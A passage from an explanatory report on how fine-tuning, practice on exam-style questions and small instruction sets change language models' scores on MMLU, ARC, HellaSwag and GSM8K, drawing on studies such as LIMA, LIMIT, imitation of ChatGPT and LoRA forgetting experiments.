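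A few hundred wrong answers can't have taught Mistral much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the knowledge was already in the model and that the training made it usable. They connect this to the idea that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pre-training, which was proposed with LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues measured 78.6% for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge without fine-tuning when the prompt showed all the options. Most of the rise from 60.0% to 81.2% therefore seems to make up for the weakness of completion scoring on this test.

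The 96.3% on HellaSwag, slightly above the human score, needs more caution. Only the wrong endings are machine-written, so training one copy of the model on right endings and another on wrong endings is a good way to build a detector of machine-written text. Such a detector could score very well without understanding the scene. Testing the two copies on the endings without the scene would show how much of the score comes from style. The two-copy model also can't easily write text, so its score is not that of a usable chatbot.

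The table also shows that fine-tuning only one of two models can reverse their ranking. After training on right and wrong answers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama beats the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral on ARC by 13 points. When both models get that training, Mistral leads by 8.0 points, close to its 7.8-point lead before either was fine-tuned.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, turned this into a general method of fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions before scoring it. They applied it to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, including Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For MMLU, they trained each model for three passes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, some 30 million tokens in all.

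They wanted to know why newer models did better than older ones that had used as much computing in pre-training. They estimated this computing, *C*, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations. They then fitted the following equation to the models' scores:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy and *r* is the score from guessing, 25% on MMLU. The constant *c* marks the amount of compute below which models do no better than guessing, and *α* is how fast accuracy rises above that amount. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. November 2023 is roughly when developers began to report including instruction data in pre-training or choosing their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

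The extra training reduced *θ* on MMLU from 7.3 percentage points to −0.5, which is not statistically different from zero. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, training on mathematical problems removed a 19-point lead. Older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested whether practice alone could produce such a lead. They fine-tuned only the older models on the practice questions and compared them with the same models without that practice. The practised models led by 8.6 points on MMLU, close to the gap between newer and older models. This lead disappeared after both groups practised further. The newer and older models also scored within half a point of each other when the newer ones got the best of five learning rates and the older ones kept the standard setting, so their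 equal scores were not due to training settings that happened to suit older models.

After heavy practice, models with more pre-training compute still scored higher, and the equation accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. Practice changed a model's rank by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve.

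Practice also lets much smaller models score above chance. The older models' MMLU scores began to climb at around 10²² training operations, about what Pythia-6.9B used. After 64,000 practice questions, their scores began to climb at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly what Pythia-410M used.

The comparison holds compute equal, but not model size. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and the two used similar amounts of pre-training compute. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion. A small model can evidently match an older one almost nine times its size by training on far more text, even if that text isn't narrow.

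The results are less informative about curated data. The 56 models include none of Microsoft's phi series. The newer group includes models trained on carefully chosen data, such as Gemma and Llama 3, but this choice of data produced no visible average gain on MMLU once every model had been trained on exam-style questions. An average over many models could still hide a real gain in a few. In a closely related regression, the standard error was 0.9 points, so even an average advantage of about a point would be hard to detect.

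### Practice is different from contamination

A model trained on other exams learns how to answer a question with four lettered options, and removing copies of test questions from the training data does not prevent this. Such training is not contamination, which the phi models have also been suspected of, because it includes none of MMLU's questions or answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed how the same questions were scored to test whether practice or contamination explained the newer models' lead. The table gives that lead in percentage points at equal compute. "None" means no statistically significant difference.

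| Test | Completion scoring | Multiple-choice scoring | Multiple-choice scoring after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | none | 7.3 | none |
| ARC-Challenge | none | 12.0 | none |
| HellaSwag | none | 11.4 | none |

Newer models were ahead only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorised the right answers, we would expect them to have some lead under completion scoring too. A model might instead have memorised a question together with its letter, which would help only in the letter format. The last column makes that unlikely as the main cause, because the practice set consisted of training questions from other tests and could not have given older models the memorised MMLU answers they lacked. Contamination may still have raised the scores of individual models, but it does not seem to explain the general pattern.

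*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives more direct evidence that knowing a fact and using it in a test are separate abilities. It tests one model on the same facts in several formats during pre-training. The model became competent at completing sentences with the facts by step 70,000, at answering multiple-choice questions about them by step 99,000, and at judging whether a statement was true much later.

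### Whether practice should count

One objection to correcting for practice is that it might penalise developers for teaching their models something useful. Pupils legitimately learn by practising on past papers, and a model that handles exam questions well has a real skill.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept much of this. They call training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners used to thin air had an advantage, and sports authorities responded by letting everyone train at altitude. Similarly, giving every model the same training on the test task does not make a model that already had such training any worse.

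They object to treating a higher score as evidence of better pre-training. Training on 30 million tokens of exam questions was enough to remove a seven-point lead on MMLU, whereas Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The ordinary score is useful for choosing a model to use as it comes, but a comparison of pre-training texts should use models that have both trained on exam questions.

Practice during pre-training could also teach more than the format. If so, newer models should keep some of their lead after all the models have practised, as they did on two harder tests. The lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Poorly matched practice may partly explain the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo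 and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6. The remaining lead on MATH could reflect a real improvement in the newer models.

Developers also have good reason to train models on exam-style questions as long as rankings reward it. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces exactly one such equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

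### Rankings after equal practice

If uneven practice distorts scores, different tests should rank models more similarly once practice is evened out. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 tests, including HellaSwag and both ARC sets but not MMLU. They fine-tuned each model separately on each test's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

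The average agreement between two tests, measured by Kendall's *τ*, rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice. Kendall's *τ* is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, two tests agreed on about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement artificially, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each base model predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed well with the test rankings after fine-tuning, with an average *τ* of 0.78. The rankings after fine-tuning therefore seem to reflect something already present in the base models. They also broadly follow the amount of compute used in pre-training.

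The choice of tests may have made agreement look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues dropped five tests on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. The models that failed were mostly very small, like those considered here, so the results exclude cases where equal practice did not work for them. The method also needs training questions, which many newer tests lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses this problem by using a single training example, followed by reinforcement learning on the test's own questions. On two mathematics tests, this also brought conflicting rankings much closer together.

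One of the largest changes was on NQ-Open, a test of closed-book recall, where average agreement with the other tests' model rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Some models may score poorly on recall partly because they have had little training in giving short factual answers. But rankings don't show how far apart the models are, so a small model could hold the same place on ARC and NQ-Open and still recall far fewer facts than the models above it.

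## Instruction fine-tuning on few examples: LIMA and imitations of ChatGPT

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model, LIMA, on only 1,000 examples. People liked its answers at least as much as GPT-4's on 43% of test prompts, and GPT-4 was then the strongest chatbot available. LIMA became the standard example of how much a small, carefully chosen dataset can achieve. But it has 65 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from LLaMA, Meta's general model.

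LIMA is therefore evidence about what a few good examples can add to a pretrained model. If they could add a lot, a small model fine-tuned on the right thousand examples might match a larger one on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. Several later experiments tested this on smaller models, using benchmark scores instead of preference judgments.

### How LIMA was made and judged

The 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers came from six sources:

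| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange forums on science and technology | 200 |
| Other Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking and travel | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| A creative-writing forum on Reddit | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of tasks | 50 |
| Zhou and colleagues themselves | 200 |

LIMA took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer only if readers gave it a score of at least 10. It dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. It also included 200 answers that the researchers wrote themselves in one consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. As a result, the answers mostly sound like the same helpful assistant, although the prompts vary widely. The full dataset has about 750,000 tokens,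 less than a millionth of the pre-training text of a typical general model from 2023.

Zhou and colleagues built the set to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for training a model to be a useful assistant, then shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue text in many styles, including that of a patient expert, and fine-tuning makes it respond in that one. If so, a few examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

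Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The raters also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. Because both models started from the same base, this is the paper's best evidence that a small, carefully chosen training set can beat a much larger one.

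Zhou and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. They compared the model only with other versions of itself, so these results don't show whether good examples can make up for size.

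The LIMA paper reports no scores on HellaSwag, ARC or MMLU, but one of its results hints that such scores might not follow people's preferences. As fine-tuning went on, LIMA's answers improved, but the model got worse at predicting Stack Exchange text it hadn't trained on. Completion scoring relies on the same kind of prediction, so a better chatbot could well get a lower HellaSwag score.

### LIMA's examples on standard benchmarks

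In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two other base models on LIMA's examples and did run the benchmarks. They used MosaicML's general models MPT-7B and MPT-30B, which have 7 and 30 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned both on MosaicML's own instruction sets, which contain nearly 60,000 examples each and have shorter questions and answers, closer to those in benchmarks.

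Their evaluation covers 34 benchmarks in five categories, with scores corrected for guessing so that zero means chance. MMLU and both ARC sets come under world knowledge, and HellaSwag under language understanding. Each category also includes other tests, so the results are only a rough guide to any single one. In per cent:

| Base model | Fine-tuning examples | World knowledge | Language understanding | Reading comprehension | Average of all five |
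|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | none | 35.6 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | LIMA's 1,000 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 37.2 | 34.1 |
| MPT-7B | 59,300 benchmark-like | 40.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 36.0 |
| MPT-30B | none | 49.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 42.9 |
| MPT-30B | LIMA's 1,000 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 benchmark-like | 49.4 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 46.6 |
| MPT-30B | 56,200 benchmark-like | 48.7 | 50.5 | 60.2 | 46.1 |

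Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised world knowledge scores by just under 2 points and language understanding scores by about 1. Moving from the 7-billion to the 30-billion-parameter base model raised those scores by 13.5 and 9 points. No fine-tuned version of the smaller model scored as high as the untuned larger one in any of the five categories.

Even these small gains are uncertain, because Jha and colleagues trained each model only once. They also report two averages for the untuned MPT-7B that differ by 0.9 points, slightly more than the model gained from LIMA. A fifth of LIMA's examples and many of HellaSwag's passages come from wikiHow, so part of the gain in language understanding could come from familiarity with that site's style.

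The MPT-30B results suggest that the type of example matters more than the number. A random 1,000 of the benchmark-like examples worked about as well as all 56,200. They raised the reading comprehension score by 10 points, while LIMA's 1,000 lowered it by 3. One of the reading tests accepts only an exact short answer, which may have penalised a model trained on LIMA's long replies.

When GPT-4 judged the same models on open-ended prompts, the order reversed. It preferred the LIMA version of MPT-30B in 61% of comparisons with the version trained on all 56,200 examples, and in nearly 80% of comparisons with the version trained on 1,000 of those examples.

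For separate HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU scores, one has to look at somewhat larger instruction sets. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nine sets of 12,800 examples. They also fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on nine sets, mostly of 51,200 examples. These are the lowest and highest scores at each size, in per cent:

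| Base model | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2 to 60.6 | 55.7 to 59.2 | 33.8 to 45.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 to 68.8 | 66.6 to 70.9 | 60.0 to 63.3 |

On all three tests, the large model's worst score is higher than the small model's best. The large model was fine-tuned on more examples, but halving their number barely changed its scores. Nguyen and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the table shows only how much the choice of examples matters.

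For the small model, the choice of fine-tuning set matters mainly on MMLU, and mainly because of Open Orca. The model scored 45.7% after training on Open Orca, but between 33 and 37% with seven of the other eight sets. Open Orca consists of GPT-4's answers to questions that researchers had adapted from older benchmarks, so the higher score probably comes, again, from practice on benchmark-style questions. Under OLMES, the same base model scores 46.2% without any fine-tuning, so Open Orca may have done little more than bring out knowledge the model already had.

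GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect this difference. GPT-4 rated Open Orca almost as highly as its top-rated set, which scored 9 points lower on MMLU.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a cheap source of good training examples. In 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models.

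"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Most of the data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. The rest included some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. To test the effect of more data, the study used training sets ranging from 300,000 to 150 million tokens, the largest of which is 200 times the size of LIMA's.

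About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70% of the imitation answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues tested the same kind of training on three benchmarks. These were MMLU, HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and Natural Questions (a closed-book recall test based on questions people had typed into Google). Scores on all three stayed flat or fell as they added ChatGPT output, but improved steadily with larger base models.

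They also trained directly for one of the tests, Natural Questions. They took ten questions and answers from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time and had it write 6,000 more like them. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions in per cent. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Varied ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
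| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the 6,000 questions closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, and over a third of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untuned 13-billion-parameter model, but 5 points lower than the tuned one.

The 6,000 trivia questions may have improved recall partly because some covered the same facts as the test, but format is probably the more important reason they helped while a far larger set of conversations made recall worse. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the expected few words. Conversations with ChatGPT train a model to reply in paragraphs, while short trivia questions train it to reply with a name or a date. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the data conflicted with the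 benchmarks. If so, part of the fall from 17% to 10% came from answers in the wrong format, and the model may have forgotten much less than the score suggests.

### Why raters and benchmarks disagreed

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the high ratings to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same only 13% of the time. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 classified 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards.

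An answer can have all these qualities and still be wrong. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on an older one, ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with a general statement, list the differences and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's points are mostly right and the imitation model's are all wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject may reasonably call these two confident, well-organised answers a tie, since checking every claim would take far longer than reading them. Gudibande and colleagues had also left programming questions out of the rating task because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, which removed some of the prompts on which errors would have been easiest to prove.

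The kind of question probably matters too, because open-ended prompts can hide gaps in knowledge even from a careful judge. One of LIMA's training prompts is a request for an interesting fact about geography, which a model can answer with any such fact it knows. But a benchmark question requires a particular fact, and a model that lacks it gets the question wrong.

GPT-4's judgments of the answers showed much the same preferences, so careless crowd workers can't fully explain the ratings. The ratings still indicate how well a model follows instructions. The original LLaMA often failed to stay on task. Fine-tuning mostly fixed this, which is a real improvement for users.

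### A thousand general examples against a thousand for the task

The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that a few examples should be enough for most skills, including those with checkable answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

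They used two tasks. One was GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The other was SubQA, whose questions take two steps, such as working out who played a certain film role and then which government post that person held. They also had GPT-4o say which copy's answers it preferred. All figures are in per cent:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA's examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA's copy | GPT-4o preferred the task copy |
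|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.2 |
| SubQA | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the copy that got about six problems in seven wrong. The other copy had learned to write brief sub-questions and answers, which presumably looked less helpful. On SubQA, the judge's preferences agreed with the accuracy scores, so this kind of judge isn't always misleading.

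Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of task examples, using up to 10,000 where they had enough. Accuracy kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

*P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The curve must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a few hundred examples were too few to reach that point. Larger models in the same family scored higher with the same data and often gained more from additional examples, so giving a larger and a smaller model the same extra examples may widen the gap between them.

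To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

This conclusion depends on what it means for a model to have learned something in pre-training. Several thousand worked problems might teach the model new mathematics or only make it more reliable at using mathematics it already knows. Either would reduce reasoning mistakes.

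### The hypothesis measured in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the matter by measuring how much information a model needs to be given before it can do a task. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it:

*C*(*T*, *δ*) = the smallest len(*P*) such that score(*P*) ≥ *δ*

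*T* is the task, *δ* is the chosen score and len(*P*) is the length of program *P* in bits. A second quantity, *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), covers programs that can also use a pre-trained model with parameters *θ*. The model's size doesn't count towards the length. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model and a short one with it.

In an invented example, a program has to answer a quiz on the capitals of 195 countries. Without a model, it has to contain the whole list. If each country and its capital take 18 characters, at 8 bits per character, the list takes about 28,000 bits. If a pre-trained model can already name 150 of the capitals correctly but tends to add unnecessary text, the 40-character instruction "Reply with the name of the capital only." makes it usable.

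| Program | Length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The full list, without a model | 28,080 | 100% |
| The instruction, with the model | 320 | 77% |
| The instruction and the 45 missing capitals, with the model | 6,800 | 100% |

A very short program gets the model to 77% because the instruction only has to draw out knowledge the model already has. The remaining 23 points take 20 times as many bits because the program has to supply each missing fact. Whether the task looks "superficial" therefore depends on the target score.

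Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for a real task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues set an upper limit by finding short programs that worked. Some programs contain only a prompt with instructions or solved examples. Others contain compressed training examples, which they use to fine-tune the model before answering, or a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. They tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

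| Base model | Task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

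Before any adaptation, Olmo3 7B scored 22.6 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. None of the unadapted models scored above 30% on GSM8K.

Half a kilobyte holds only a few sentences, too little to teach arithmetic, so the 72.2% score is strong evidence that Olmo3 32B had learned most of the necessary mathematics in pre-training. Raising the score to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a few examples leave room for improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis requires only that a few examples produce a high score, not the highest possible one.

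The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is much less impressive. It is about as large as the model itself, so it probably just stores a complete fine-tuned copy. That size must be a very loose upper limit, because the largest training set in the study is only about 30 million bits, and a program could in principle contain those examples and repeat the fine-tuning. Even so, the 3-billion-parameter model's best score at any program length was 9 points below that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

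Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no natural cut-off for how short a "short" program must be. The tasks also depend more on skill than on memory. A closed-book recall test would be closer to the capitals quiz, where each missing fact makes the program longer.

### Few-example reasoning sets on small models

Since 2025, several teams have tried the same approach on harder mathematics, using long worked solutions. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 such solutions and raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school pupils, from 16.5% to 57.1%. An older Qwen1.5 model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same solutions, reached only 10.0%, probably because its pre-training data contained less mathematical text, of lower quality. A similar project, s1, started from the same Qwen2.5 model. *Climbing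 the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that, for this model, selecting examples carefully made little difference, while adding more brought steadily smaller gains.

The evidence for small models is less encouraging. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the smallest often learned less from long solutions than from short ones. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), fine-tuning on Light-R1, a set of worked solutions, lowered the average scores of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version improved overall, but its score on one of the mathematics tests fell from 37.1% to 28.3%. This isn't a direct test of LIMO's method on small base models, because Light-R1 is much larger than LIMO's set and the Qwen models had already been through instruction fine-tuning.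 Still, the results make it doubtful that LIMO's 817 long solutions would help a 3-billion-parameter model as much as they helped one ten times its size.

### What a few examples can change in a score

Fine-tuning on a few examples most easily changes the format of a model's responses. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA often lost track of longer conversations, because all its training examples had a single question and answer. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. A small base model could likewise gain many points on MMLU just by learning to answer with letters.

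Fine-tuning also affects whether a model answers at all. Raghavendra and colleagues left the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B out of one experiment because it tended to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. On a closed-book test that only counts right answers, a model that guesses will score higher than one that knows the same facts but declines when unsure. Refusals don't affect multiple-choice scoring, because the model never writes a reply.

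A few examples can bring out a skill, as they did on GSM8K, but only if the model learned it in pre-training. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to a copy of Olmo3 7B with random parameters, it scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained model.

New facts are harder to add in bulk. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned the base model on a question about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, but on follow-up questions that needed one more step, it rose only from 12% to 37%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach facts, but more or less one at a time, and developers don't know which facts a test will cover. Gudibande and colleagues add that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess.

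A thousand fine-tuning examples might supply a thousand facts, but TriviaQA alone has about 95,000 questions. To match a larger model's general knowledge through fine-tuning, a developer would need a set of examples closer in size to the pre-training text. Gudibande and colleagues reach the same conclusion about imitating ChatGPT.

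## Fine-tuning on one subject and its effect on general scores

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples leaves most of a model's knowledge unchanged. Fine-tuning on a whole subject, such as programming, uses far more text and can teach the model much more, but it can also lower its scores on everything else, which researchers call forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming exercises. In the worst case, the model's average score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and a third common-sense test fell from about 65% to 41%.

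### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *A* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *B* with *r* rows and *k* columns. It then replaces *W* with

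*W*′ = *W* + *γAB*

The scaling factor *γ* is fixed, and the developer chooses the rank, *r*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096, *W* has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. At rank 256, they have an eighth as many. The product *AB* has the same shape as *W*, so every number in *W* can change, but the changes depend on each other. At rank 1, for example, every row of *AB* is a multiple of the same row. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

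Biderman and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7B with both methods. They trained some copies to predict raw text, using up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. This report counts that as fine-tuning because it starts from a finished base model, though it is often called continued pre-training. They trained other copies on questions with answers, using either 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, for up to 16 passes.

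The researchers measured progress in the subject with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. For general ability, they averaged HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, in which a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to. These are some of the results, in per cent, with LoRA at rank 256:

| Training data | Amount | Full: subject | Full: general | LoRA: subject | LoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
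| Python code | 1 billion tokens | 17.2 | 62.5 | 14.3 | 64.3 |
| Python code | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 | 15.9 | 63.6 |
| Python code | 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 | 19.3 | 63.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 61.8 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| Programming exercises | 4 passes | 47.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
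| Mathematics problems | 1 pass | 60.4 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 4 passes | 64.2 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics problems | 16 passes | 59.9 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 56.7 |

The LoRA copies trained the least average about 65% on the general tests, which is presumably close to the original model's score. Guessing would average 33%, because WinoGrande has two options per question and the other tests have four. After 16 passes over the programming exercises, the fully fine-tuned copy scored 41.4%, so it had lost about three-quarters of its lead over guessing.

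LoRA's advantage on raw code comes partly from learning less. After 20 billion tokens, the LoRA copy was about as good at programming as the fully fine-tuned copy was after 4 billion, and at those points their general scores differed by only 2 points. The advantage was much larger on the programming exercises, where full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7% and LoRA needed four. Full fine-tuning's general average was by then 44.6%, compared with LoRA's 63.1%. LoRA had no such advantage on mathematics, where full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages taught the model far more than LoRA did and lowered its general score by the same amount.

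Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical pages are mostly English sentences, so they resemble the original training text more than code does. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may also have contributed. Of the rates they tried, the best for full fine-tuning was five times higher for code than for mathematics.

The paper gives only the average of the three general tests, so HellaSwag and ARC scores could have fallen by different amounts. It reports MMLU for one training set, the Tülu mixture of conversations, science, mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning on that mixture raised MMLU above the base model's score, to 50.7% after two passes, and the other three tests showed no sign of forgetting until later passes. The variety of the training data seems to have limited forgetting.

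### Gains in arithmetic and losses elsewhere

Small models can lose more on general scores when fine-tuned on one subject. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned four sizes of Flan-T5 on school arithmetic. A much larger OpenAI model wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems, and the researchers kept the 130,000 that reached the right answer.

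They didn't run HellaSwag, ARC or MMLU. Their measure of general ability was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks such as working out dates and judging causes. Each model took it twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step. The mathematics column averages GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems. All figures are in per cent, before and after fine-tuning:

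| Flan-T5 size | Mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 4.5 → 19.6 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 9.2 → 25.7 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 19.0 → 29.2 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 36.0 → 40.8 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The specialised 250-million-parameter model matches an unspecialised model 12 times its size in mathematics. When both have the same training, the larger one scores nearly 10 points higher.

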